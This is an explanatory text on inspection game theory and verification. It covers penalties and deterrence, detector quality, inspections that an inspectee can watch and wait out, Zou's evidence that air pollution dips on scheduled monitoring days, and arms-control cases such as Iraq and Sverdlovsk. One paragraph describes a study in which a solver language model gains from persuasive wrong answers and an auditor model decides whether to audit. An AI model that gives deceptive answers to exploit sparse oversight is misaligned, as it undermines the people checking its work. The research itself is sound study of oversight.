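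The conclusion may not hold if inspectors care about the size of the penalty. The Munich operator does, and its passengers evade less when the fine goes up. A police force might also care more about catching people for offences that carry heavy sentences. William Bianco also objected in 1990 that the inspector and the inspectee may strike a deal under which the inspectee refrains from crime.

Anticipating criticism, Tsebelis argues that the equilibrium rates survive if the players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs, or if they switch to whichever choice has been working better. He also claims that the rates survive if the police plan ahead and the public only reacts, because at any higher rate of enforcement everybody would comply and the police would want to cut back. This last argument holds only if the police are free to cut back. If something binds them to a rate just above the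 equilibrium one, people comply, and a heavier penalty then allows fewer patrols without crime returning.

Tsebelis's field evidence is indirect. He cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, in which Nagin found that research had not rigorously confirmed any deterrent effect of penalties. But Nagin also called the evidence woefully inadequate for estimating the size of any effect. Data that poor could fail to show an effect even if one existed, so the review gives Tsebelis little support.

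### Penalties in the laboratory

Experiments can change the penalty and hold everything else fixed. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) introduced a design for testing the paradox. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) reports two experiments with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them inspectors and the other half inspectees, who could steal from each other. In each of 30 periods, it formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors and assigned one inspector to each inspectee.

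For each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection and received 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment for a discovered theft was 6 points in half of the periods and 25 in the other half. Because the inspector's reward did not depend on the punishment, the model predicts that inspectees steal half of the time under either punishment, while the inspection rate drops from 83% under the smaller punishment to 20% under the larger one.

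The observed figures in the table give the range for the middle half of the periods. The first experiment began with the low punishment and the second with the high one.

| | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, low punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| First experiment, high punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
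| Second experiment, low punishment | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| Second experiment, high punishment | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

When the punishment was heavier, inspectors inspected less often, as Tsebelis predicted, but the drop was much smaller than he predicted. Inspectees also stole less, which he did not expect. Using the midpoints of these ranges as rough estimates, thefts in the first experiment fell by about a third, from 60 to 40 per 100 opportunities, but discovered thefts fell by more than half, from about 31 to 14. Someone who judged the punishment by the number of discovered thefts would have overestimated its effect on theft, because part of the drop came from inspectors looking less often.

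Rauhut and Junker explain the results with simulated players who remember how often their opponents have stolen or inspected and choose the better reply. Without randomness, these players average the equilibrium rates over a thousand periods, with large swings. When chance has about as much weight in each decision as calculation, the simulated rates resemble the human ones. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. The fit is suggestive, but randomness pulls all rates towards 50%, and most of the human rates were near 50%. The participants also had only 15 periods at each level of punishment, and Tsebelis himself expected higher penalties to reduce crime in the short run. The experiments are evidence against using his result to predict what happens soon after a penalty rises, but they don't show whether it holds in the long run.

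Another team compared fines with bonuses, using employers and workers instead of police and thieves. According to Social Science Space's *The truth about bonuses* (2011), the team paired more than 100 volunteers at random over multiple rounds. In each round, the worker chose high or low effort while the employer decided whether to inspect. In some versions, inspected workers received a bonus for high effort, and in others, a fine for low effort.

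According to *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), the standard theory predicts that fines will deter violations in this game and that bonuses will encourage them. The prediction for fines fits an inspector who collects the money, like the Munich operator. The ticket game shows how a bonus for honesty can increase evasion. Suppose the operator has to pay 1.5 to every honest passenger it checks. Checking honest passengers then costs more, so the operator keeps checking only if there are more evaders to find. Evasion in the new equilibrium is 4.9%, nearly twice the old rate.

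In the experiment, harsher fines almost halved shirking compared with a version that had neither fines nor bonuses, according to a University of Nottingham report (2011). Bonuses led employers to inspect less, and workers shirked slightly more. *Inducing Good Behaviour*, a research briefing by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, adds that employers and workers together earned 19% more under fines than under bonuses, although fines left workers worse off than having neither. The drop in shirking doesn't contradict Tsebelis, because the theory for this game predicted that fines would reduce it. The Leipzig experiments test his claim more directly.

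The same trade-off appears in training language models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train two models together, a solver that answers and an auditor that decides whether to check the answer. The solver gains from giving a persuasive but wrong answer. In equilibrium, the share of bad answers depends only on the auditor's rewards. If the auditor gains 1 for catching a bad answer, loses 0.1 for each audit and loses another 0.2 for a false alarm, a quarter of the answers are bad. Doubling the gap between the solver's reward and its punishment halves the number of audits but doesn't change the share of bad answers.

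Agarwal and colleagues also find that the two models do not converge to this equilibrium as they learn, so their method uses an outer program to keep changing the rewards. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the method cut confident wrong answers on programming tasks by up to 52%. This result supports the training method, but it doesn't test whether heavier penalties leave the share of bad answers unchanged.

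### Better detectors that leave more doubt

In the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration asked for verification systems that would give unambiguous evidence. O'Neill shows that a better system can be more ambiguous than a worse one when it signals a violation. His game resembles the example with many inspectees. A state's gain from undetected cheating is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only the state knows it. A cheating state loses 1 if accused. The observing government gets 1 if it rightly stays silent, −1 if it misses a violation and 0 if it accuses, so it accuses only if it thinks a violation is at least as likely as not.

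O'Neill compares the two indicators from the last section. The better one catches more violations and raises fewer false alarms. With the weaker indicator, the government always accuses after a guilty signal and occasionally after an innocent one. With the better indicator, it accuses after 62% of guilty signals and never after an innocent one. Applied to 1,000 occasions, his figures give the following results.

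| | Weaker indicator | Better indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 533 | 116 |
| Accusations | 273 | 109 |
| False accusations | 103 | 55 |
| Violations without an accusation | 363 | 62 |

The government thinks there is a 63% chance that the state has cheated after a guilty signal from the weaker indicator, but only a 50% chance after one from the better indicator. The better indicator's signal is stronger evidence by itself, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 compared with 1.5. But a state that knows about the better indicator rarely dares to cheat, so a false alarm is as likely as a violation to have caused the signal.

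Occasions without an accusation are much easier to interpret. A violation has occurred in half of them under the weaker indicator and in about 7% under the better one. O'Neill argues that officials who judged a system by how certain it left them were using the wrong standard, because a system's purpose is to deter violations and avoid false alarms. The Reagan officials would have preferred the weaker indicator, even though it leads to more than four times as many violations.

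A better detector doesn't always reduce cheating, though. In a second example by O'Neill, the new indicator catches slightly more violations than the old one (46% against 44%) and raises half as many false alarms (10% against 20%). It works especially well when the government is cautious, so the government demands stronger evidence than before to make an accusation. A violator becomes slightly less likely to be accused, and cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both sides still prefer the new indicator because it leads to far fewer false accusations. An analyst who saw accusations fall after the change would be wrong to conclude that the indicator had deterred more states.

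The same reasoning applies to how plausible a violation looks. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. Some commentators thought a test unlikely because the sea there is especially rough. O'Neill asks whether a government that wanted to hide a test might have chosen the place for that very reason. In his model, making cheating harder always makes it less likely, so the rough sea is evidence against a test even if a cheater would anticipate this argument.

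Wittman (1989) derives several "paradoxes of information" in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, including that countries use a verification technology less often the better it is. In the ticket game, inspectors who missed half of the evaders they checked made twice as many checks as inspectors who missed none, and the overall probability of detection was the same. The number of inspections is therefore a poor guide to the strength of detection, since an inspectorate that makes fewer visits may have better instruments.

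### A partner whose preferences are unknown

So far the inspector has known what kind of inspectee he faces, or at least how gains are distributed. Weissenberger asks how strict a verification system the inspector should build when he doesn't know whether his treaty partner is a determined violator, a committed complier or a state that good verification would deter. Weissenberger's example is a limit on the size of nuclear tests. A seismic monitor gives an uncertain reading, and the inspector has to choose the threshold above which he will challenge the other side. A lower threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms.

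Leave out the determined violators for now, and let p be the probability that the partner is the deterrable kind. The inspector values a lawful test that he accepts at 1 and a violation that he accepts at 0. Challenging a lawful test is worth 0.7 to him and challenging a violation 0.3, as in one of Weissenberger's illustrations. Suppose that any setting strict enough to deter would challenge 30% of lawful tests. Both kinds of partner would then comply, and the inspector would get

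0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91.

If he did not verify, the complier would comply and the deterrable state would violate, so his payoff would be 1 − p. Deterrence therefore gives him a higher payoff, despite the false alarms, only if p is above about 9%.

Below that level the inspector does best to choose a very lenient setting and give up on deterrence. With p at 5%, and the relation between catches and false alarms from Weissenberger's illustration, the inspector would challenge about 5% of violations and 0.1% of lawful tests. His payoff would hardly differ from not verifying at all. The possibility of determined violators changes the purpose of the system, since no setting deters them. It also strengthens the case for verification, because challenging a violation is better than accepting it.

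Inspectors who trust their partners have good reason to inspect them weakly. Ten tests without a challenge under the lenient setting would lower the probability of a violator only from 5% to about 3%. The inspector's trust explains both the weak detection and much of the clean record, so the record can do little to justify that trust. In 1991, when American views of the Soviet Union were changing and some analysts had begun to argue for less strict verification, Weissenberger found that their advice fitted his model if the partner was likely enough to be complying. Those analysts could have learned little about whether they were right from a record collected under less strict verification.

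### False alarms and announced plans

In the first section, false alarms led to some cheating again because they gave the authority a reason to stop verifying a compliant state. Avenhaus shows how an inspector can remove that cheating. In this model, the inspector always verifies and chooses only how sensitive the test is. Under inspector leadership, he announces the sensitivity in advance and must keep to it.

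False alarms also reduce the state's reward for complying. If each of them costs a compliant state F, the deterrence threshold becomes

**(G + F × false alarm chance)/(G + L)**

With G = 4, L = 1, F = 0.5 and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.81. Suppose D is exactly 0.81 at this setting. The inspector announces this setting because a less sensitive test would fail to deter violations and a more sensitive one would raise needless alarms. The state is then indifferent between complying and violating, but in the equilibrium that Avenhaus finds, it always complies.

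A state that always complies can still have violations on its record under strong inspection. The inspector reports one about once in ten years, and every report is false, so the state has only a 35% chance of ten years without a report. A state that violates every year has a 60% chance if its inspector has D = 0.05 and raises no false alarms. A clean ten-year record is therefore more likely for the constant violator under weak inspection than for the complier under strong inspection, unless somebody investigates the alarms and clears the innocent.

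O'Neill doubts that governments can bind themselves in this way. The plan requires the inspector to act on an alarm even when he believes the other side has complied and he would rather keep quiet to preserve the treaty. In Avenhaus's equilibrium, the inspector would believe after every alarm that the other side had complied. O'Neill thinks a sensible government would back out unless some mechanism forced it to keep its commitment, and he assumes no such mechanism in his model. An inspector who quietly dropped the alarms would have a record with fewer reported violations, and a state that noticed would have a reason to start cheating.

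## What happens when the violator can watch the inspections and wait?

In the games so far, the inspectee knew how likely an inspection was but had to act before finding out whether one would come. Many inspectees can also see how many inspections have already taken place. If a treaty allows ten visits a year, the host country can count them and, after the tenth, break the rule for the rest of the year without risk. It may comply for months while waiting for the inspector to run out of visits, and its record for those months will be clean.

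### A fixed number of inspections

Dresher modelled this situation in his memorandum on arms control. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspectee learns of each inspection as it happens. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe the same game with a customs inspector and a smuggler.

Dresher solved the game for an inspectee that wants to violate once and for one that violates as often as it can. Von Stengel allows any number of intended violations in between and lets each have a different reward. His example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the reward is largest when the thief has enough for a bomb. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period and never reveals an earlier one. Detection ends the game, on the assumption that a known violator will face much tighter surveillance. Until then the inspectee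 keeps whatever it has gained.

Let V(n, m, k) be the inspector's expected payoff with n periods left, m inspections left and k violations still intended. The next violation has a reward of r, and the inspectee loses b × r if the inspector detects it, so the penalty factor b is L/G in the earlier notation. In the basic version, one side's gain is the other's loss. The inspector's payoffs in the first period are then

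| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | V(n−1, m−1, k) | b × r, and the game ends |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | V(n−1, m, k) | V(n−1, m, k−1) − r |

Three of the four cells contain a shorter version of the same game, so we can solve it by working backwards from the end. If the inspector can inspect in every remaining period, the inspectee complies and V is 0. If he has no inspections left, the inspectee violates in every period until it has carried out all k violations, and the inspector loses the sum of the rewards for those violations.

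In between, both sides randomise. Von Stengel finds that the chance of an inspection in the first period is

**inspection probability = s(n−1, m−1) / s(n, m)**

The numbers s(n, m) follow the rule of Pascal's triangle, s(n, m) = s(n−1, m−1) + s(n−1, m), starting from s(n, 0) = 1 and s(n, n) = (1 + b)^n. This makes s(n, m) the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m−i) for i from 0 to m, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n.

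If detection ends the game with no further penalty (b = 0), the formula gives m/n, and every schedule of visits is equally likely. With a penalty, a smaller chance of inspection is enough to deter violations, so the inspector can save more visits for later. For example, if b = 1 and the inspector has one visit to make in twelve months, the probability of making it is 1/13 in each of the first eleven months and 2/13 in December.

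### Two periods and one inspection

The smallest interesting case has two periods, one inspection and one intended violation. The inspectee gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector detects it. Here s(1, 0) is 1 and s(2, 1) is 3, so the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/3.

At that rate the inspectee is indifferent. If it violates at once, it gains 1 two times in three and loses 1 one time in three, an average gain of 1/3. If it waits, it gains 1 whenever the inspector has already used his inspection, which is also worth 1/3. The inspectee's own chance of violating in the first period is 1/3 too, because this makes the inspector indifferent between inspecting now and later. The game can then go four ways:

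| First period | Probability | Second period | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection, violation | 1/9 | Game is over | Violation reported |
| Inspection, compliance | 2/9 | Inspectee violates unseen | Clean |
| No inspection, violation | 2/9 | Inspection finds nothing | Clean |
| No inspection, compliance | 4/9 | Inspectee complies under inspection | Clean |

The record is clean in 8 cases out of 9, and in half of those cases there was an undetected violation. An analyst who knew the game would put the chance of a violation at 5/9, or about 56%, before seeing the record. A clean record would lower her estimate only to 50%, because the inspector catches just one violation in five.

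She learns much more if she also knows when the inspection took place. If a clean inspection took place in the first period, the inspectee has certainly violated in the second. If it took place in the second period, the chance of a hidden violation is one in three. A clean inspection is good evidence about the period in which it happened, but the inspectee also learns from it that no further inspection is coming.

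The inspectee has this advantage only because it can watch the inspections. If it couldn't tell whether the inspector had already visited, the inspector could choose the period by tossing a coin. He would then have a 50% chance of catching a violation in either period, so violating would gain the inspectee nothing on average, and a slightly heavier penalty would make it comply in both periods.

### Committing to the plan

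Maschler let only the inspector announce his plan, because an inspectee that has promised to keep the rule can't openly threaten to break it. In von Stengel's version of inspector leadership, the inspector uses a "roulette wheel" with verifiable odds to decide in each period whether to inspect.

The inspector commits to the same probabilities as before, but the inspectee now complies as long as an inspection remains and violates once the last one is over. In the two-period game, the inspection takes place in the first period one time in three, and the inspectee then violates in the second. Otherwise, the inspectee complies in both periods because the inspection is still to come. The inspector never catches a violation, so every record is clean, even though a violation occurs in a third of the games.

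At a probability of exactly 1/3, the inspectee is indifferent about violating in the first period, as it was under the announced plan with false alarms in the last section. The inspector can make it prefer to wait by raising the probability slightly. At 34%, violating at once is worth 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 to the inspectee, while waiting is worth 0.34.

The clean record was weak evidence before and is now no evidence at all, because violators and compliers produce it equally often. The analyst should put the chance of a violation at one third both before and after she sees the record. This is still lower than the 50% she was left with when the inspector had made no commitment. The date of the inspection, however, now shows whether there was a violation, because one follows every early inspection and none occurs when the inspection is late.

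With the payoffs used so far, commitment doesn't help the inspector. He loses 1/3 on average either way, because a detected violation counts as a win worth 1, and without commitment he wins one game in nine.

In Maschler's game a detected violation hurts the inspector too. Suppose it costs him half as much as an undetected one. Inspecting early is now less attractive, and he will do it only if a violation is more likely. Without commitment, the inspectee's chance of violating in the first period therefore rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The results for the two-period game are:

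| | Any violation | Clean records | Clean records that hide a violation | Inspector's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, detection counts as a gain of 1 | 56% | 89% | 50% | 0.33 |
| No commitment, detection counts as a loss of 0.5 | 78% | 78% | 71% | 0.67 |
| Commitment, under either valuation | 33% | 100% | 33% | 0.33 |

With the more realistic payoffs, commitment halves the inspector's loss. In general, if his loss from a detected violation is a fraction a of his loss from an undetected one, commitment multiplies his loss in this game by (2 − a)/3. The proportional reduction is greater when a is larger, because he never finds a violation under the plan he commits to.

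The inspector will be tempted to break this commitment, though. Once he is confident that the inspectee will comply in the first period, he would rather save his inspection for the second and prevent the violation altogether. But if the inspectee expected him to do this, it would violate in the first period, and the plan would fail. The commitment works only if the inspectee can check that the wheel really determines when the inspection happens, even when the result is an early inspection that finds nothing.

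### A year of visits

Longer games are worse for an inspector with few visits. The next table applies von Stengel's formulas to a year of twelve months, with one intended violation and b = 1. The column for visible visits assumes that the inspector has committed to his plan. The last column uses simple arithmetic and assumes that visits are spread at random over the year and that the inspectee never notices them.

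| Visits per year | Chance of a visit in January | Years with an undetected violation, visible visits | Years with an undetected violation, secret visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 85% | 92% |
| 3 | 22% | 55% | 75% |
| 5 | 35% | 29% | 58% |
| 7 | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| 9 | 49% | 1% | 0% |

With seven secret visits, the detection probability is 7/12, above the deterrence threshold of 1/2, so the inspectee complies. If the inspectee can see the seven visits, it still violates in one year out of ten.

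Below the threshold, visible visits prevent more violations than secret ones. An inspectee facing five secret visits violates every year, since the odds favour it and no month is safer than another. The inspector catches it in 42% of years. If the inspectee can see the visits, it waits for a month without risk, and in 71% of years that month never comes. It violates in the other 29% and is never caught, so the inspector reports no violations.

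In some versions of the game, the inspector has less reason to hold back. Ferguson and Melolidakis imagine a firm that must dispose of 20 truckloads of toxic waste in 20 days, while an inspector can watch on only one of them. Legal disposal costs the firm 0.5 per load. Dumping a load in the river costs nothing if the inspector is absent and 1 if he is there. They find that he should inspect on the first day with probability 1/2, even though doing so leaves the river unguarded for the other 19. In von Stengel's game with the same stakes, he would inspect on the first day with probability 1/21.

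The games differ in what happens after detection. The firm is penalized for one load and carries on the next day, so only that day's risk matters to it. In von Stengel's game, an inspectee caught on the first day also loses the chance to violate on later unguarded days, so a small risk is enough to make it hesitate.

### Violations the inspector never saw

The recursion requires the players to know after each period which of the four cells they have reached. The inspector would then have to know whether the inspectee violated in a period without an inspection, and it is hard to see how he could.

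The inspector doesn't need to know whether a violation has already taken place. If the inspectee intends only one violation and has already got away with it, nothing the inspector does afterwards matters, so he can act as if the violation were still to come. With several intended violations, he can still choose the right inspection probability because its formula depends on the numbers of periods and inspections and the penalty factor, but not on the number of intended violations, k, or the rewards. Von Stengel remarks that Dresher worked out the payoffs in his two versions without computing these probabilities, and that he would most likely have noticed they were the same if he had computed them.

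Von Stengel proves that the result holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward. With two periods and one inspection left, the right inspection probability is r/(2r + f), where r is the reward for the next violation and f is the penalty if the inspector detects it. Suppose a thief gains 1 from a first theft of nuclear material and 10 from a second, which completes the bomb. If the penalty is 1 for each theft, the inspector should inspect with probability 33% before the first theft and 48% after it, so he would need to know whether the first theft has happened. If the penalty for the second theft is 10, both probabilities are 33%.

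Von Stengel defends proportional penalties by arguing that the inspectee knows what is at stake even when the inspector does not. Many real penalties are not proportional. A fixed fine, for example, is the same for a trivial breach as for a very profitable one. With such penalties, an inspector has to estimate what he has missed.

If a period has no inspection, the inspector learns nothing from the absence of a reported violation, because the detection probability for that period is zero. In the two-period game, the chance that the inspectee violated in an uninspected first period stays at one third. Under proportional penalties, the inspector doesn't need to know whether this happened to plan the next inspection. But an analyst who wants to know whether the inspectee has kept the rule also learns nothing, and she can't treat an unchanged inspection schedule as evidence that no violation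 occurred.

The inspector also can't tell repeat offenders from occasional ones. Von Stengel gives an example with three periods, one inspection and two intended violations, in which the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 5/12. If there is no inspection in that period, the inspectee violates in the second with an overall probability of 1/3, which can arise in different ways. Inspectees that complied in the first period might violate with probability 4/7 while the others stop. Alternatively, those that violated in the first period might do so again with probability 4/5 while the others keep complying. In the first case, 75% of inspectees would have attempted one violation by the end of the second period. In the second case, 42% would have attempted at least one, and most of those would have attempted two. The inspector's chance of catching someone in the second period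 is the same in both cases.

### Finding a violation sooner

Some violations leave traces that a thorough inspection will eventually find. Avenhaus considers a nuclear or chemical facility where an inspection at the end of the year is certain to reveal any violation, and less thorough interim visits may reveal it sooner. The state gains more the longer a violation goes undiscovered, so the best times to start one are at the beginning of the year and just after an interim visit.

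Suppose the state gains 10 from a violation that runs for the whole year and loses 6 if it is discovered. Without an interim visit, its net gain is 4. If inspectors visit once, at mid-year, and never miss anything, a violation can run for at most six months, whenever it starts. The state would gain at most 5 and lose 6, so it complies.

Now suppose the visit misses half of all violations. With a mid-year visit, a violation that starts in January lasts six or twelve months with equal probability, or nine on average, so the visit should come earlier. The best date is after four months, when a violation lasts eight months on average whether it starts in January or just after the visit. The state then gains about 6.7 and loses 6, so it violates. In Avenhaus's solution without false alarms, a state violates whenever the loss from discovery is less than 1/(1 + λ) of the full year's gain, where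 λ is the chance that the visit finds an existing violation. Until the violation is discovered, the state's record is as clean as a complying state's.

### Air monitors on a published calendar

Air monitoring in the United States comes close to a field test of what happens when those being inspected know the dates. Under the Clean Air Act, counties must keep particulate pollution, the fine dust in outdoor air, below national limits. Many monitors collect a sample on only one day in six, because the filters need manual work, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the coming year's dates in advance. An official estimate from 1993 put the annual cost of a site at about $21,000 on this schedule and $41,000 with daily sampling.

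Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) compares pollution on monitored and unmonitored days using satellite readings, which don't depend on the monitors' schedule. A NASA satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight airborne particles block in each 10-by-10-kilometre square. Zou matched these readings to 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. The monitors run every sixth day, so the monitored day moves through the week, and almost nothing else that affects pollution follows a six-day cycle.

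Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The five unmonitored days didn't differ significantly from one another, so the pattern was a dip on the sampling day. The gap is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Zou found no such gap around sites that sampled every day, or around monitors for hazardous pollutants that follow the six-day calendar but aren't subject to a legal limit. He also followed 490 sites that stopped monitoring, using the national calendar, which continued, to identify the days they would have sampled. The gap around them was 2.1% while they operated and practically zero afterwards.

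To test whether polluters had moved emissions to other days or reduced them, Zou compared the retired sites with sites in the same state that stayed open. After retirement, pollution rose by about 2% on the days that would have been monitored and changed little on other days. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from occasional cuts on monitored days. Sites don't close at random, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between days.

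The gap also varied widely around this average. It exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and disappeared when pollution was far below that limit. As in the game, the inspectee's behaviour depends on what it has to lose.

The inspectee here is a county, and no single factory decides how much it pollutes. Zou suspects that local governments play a part, since they face penalties and know the latest readings. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to do so on monitored days. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he examined, so it can't explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which usually run at about 60% of capacity and can more easily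 choose when to produce.

The annual limit applies to a three-year average, so a single dirty unmonitored day doesn't violate it. The problem arises when the monitored days make that average look too low. Suppose monitored days average 14.5 micrograms and the others are 7% worse, at 15.5. The true average is then 15.3, above the limit, while the monitor's record shows compliance. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the gap persists for three years and that ground-level pollution differs by the same percentage as the satellite readings. With the average gap of 1.6%, the record would wrongly show compliance only in counties very close to the limit.

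Zou's results also support more frequent sampling. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although it was significant at the ones far from any daily monitor. Random dates would be harder to exploit, but field and laboratory work needs planning, and the local governments that would have to know the dates may be the ones exploiting them.

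Even daily monitoring helps only if the monitor is running. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas.

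## What did the absence of reported violations mean in arms control?

Arms control seldom has an independent check like the satellite data that let Zou test the air monitors, but in a few cases later events revealed what inspectors had missed. Iraq lost a war, Soviet scientists defected, and a new Russian president admitted what earlier governments had denied. In these cases we can go back to the old record and ask whether almost no violations were reported because few occurred, few inspections took place, inspectors missed them, or nobody reported what inspectors found.

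| | What inspectors could check | What the record contained | What came out later | Factor near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Declared nuclear material | No diversion | A secret enrichment programme | Inspection rate at undeclared sites |
| Soviet biological weapons | Nothing | Accusations, no confirmed violation | A programme that ran until 1992 | Inspection rate everywhere |
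| Very small underground nuclear tests | Tremors and airborne traces worldwide | No clear violation | Still in dispute | Chance of finding the breach |
| Iran since June 2025 | Some sites that escaped bombing | No finding of diversion, and no assurance against it | Not yet known | Inspection rate at the bombed sites |

### Iraq's declared and undeclared sites

Iraq joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1969, promising never to make nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies this promise, checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. About twice a year its inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, compared the reactor fuel with Iraq's accounts and found nothing missing. All the fuel was still there in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

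By then Iraq had spent most of a decade on a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work went on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit. The programme was discovered in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council had given inspectors much wider powers. Their finds included electromagnetic separators of a kind the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned as inefficient.

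The earlier inspections would probably have caught Iraq if it had removed reactor fuel, but they had no chance of catching a secret plant because they never checked for one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists seven states that are known to have pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty. The IAEA missed the secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria while these states were under the older safeguards, and it also missed research in Yugoslavia and purchases abroad by South Korea. The exception was North Korea, where the IAEA's first inspections revealed that the state had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

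One detection among seven programmes gives a rough detection probability of 14% over a programme's whole life, not per year. With that probability, a clean record would lower an analyst's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 30% to 27%. Even 14% may be too high, because the seven include only programmes that became known.

The record looks much better at the declared sites. According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards in about 50 years. Deterrence could explain this, since a state that wanted a bomb could pursue one at less risk elsewhere. Iraq came closest to an exception. In August 1990 its leaders ordered engineers to extract the bomb-grade uranium from the inspected fuel. Inspectors correctly found in November that no material had been diverted, but Iraq was already preparing to divert it. The project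 was still in preparation when allied bombing ended it in January.

The discovery in Iraq led to reforms. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept. A state under the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, its workshops that make centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site, and can swab surfaces for traces of uranium. Such swabs picked up man-made uranium particles at three suspect locations in Iran.

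The protocol raised the inspection rate at undeclared sites above zero, but nobody can say by how much. Baker calls it nearly untested, because no state is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear material while under it. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force were free of undeclared nuclear activities. It had no violation to report in most of these states, but it didn't treat that as proof of compliance.

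### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but set up no inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Many officials thought the risk acceptable because they doubted that such weapons had much military use, and President Nixon had renounced the American ones in 1969.

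The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked alongside the military laboratories. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. If we consider only the treaty's own mechanisms, D was zero.

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a weapons accident the following year, but inspectors could not visit the city. Anthrax occurs among livestock in the region, so the deaths alone did little to show which explanation was right. When Soviet doctors presented their account in the United States in 1988, several leading American scientists found it plausible.

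Insiders settled the question. Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described what Biopreparat did. In 1992 President Yeltsin said that the military had caused the outbreak, and Russia acknowledged that an offensive programme had continued until that year. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier found the meat story plausible, then went to Sverdlovsk with colleagues and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The team published the map in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

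The convention's record in those years did include a public accusation, about Sverdlovsk, but accusations from a rival government are hard to assess. In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. Scientists who examined samples identified the yellow spots as bee droppings. An outsider who learned of this apparent false alarm had some reason to discount the true charge about Sverdlovsk.

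### Three inspections or seven

Seismometers can't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the test ban to let it send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. It had once asked for 20 visits a year, but by early 1963 it was asking for seven. Nikita Khrushchev, who suspected that the visits were a pretext for spying, offered no more than three. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal.

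The effect of four more visits would have depended on how many tremors remained unexplained each year, which experts disputed. Suppose there were 70, inspectors chose among them at random, and a visit to the right place always found the evidence.

| | 3 visits a year | 7 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a single secret test | 4% | 10% |
| Chance of catching at least one of five tests | 20% | 42% |
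| Loss needed to deter a single test | 22 times the gain | 9 times the gain |

Seven visits would have been clearly better than three, though neither number would have made a single test very risky. Better seismometers would have helped more. If they had reduced the unexplained tremors from 70 to 14, three visits would have had a 21% chance of catching a single test, compared with 10% for seven visits among 70 tremors.

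### A tremor near Lop Nur

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also bans underground explosions, but it has never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway, and by February 2026 the CTBTO, which runs it, had 307 of a planned 337 stations and laboratories in service. Inspectors can visit the site of a suspected test only once the treaty is in force.

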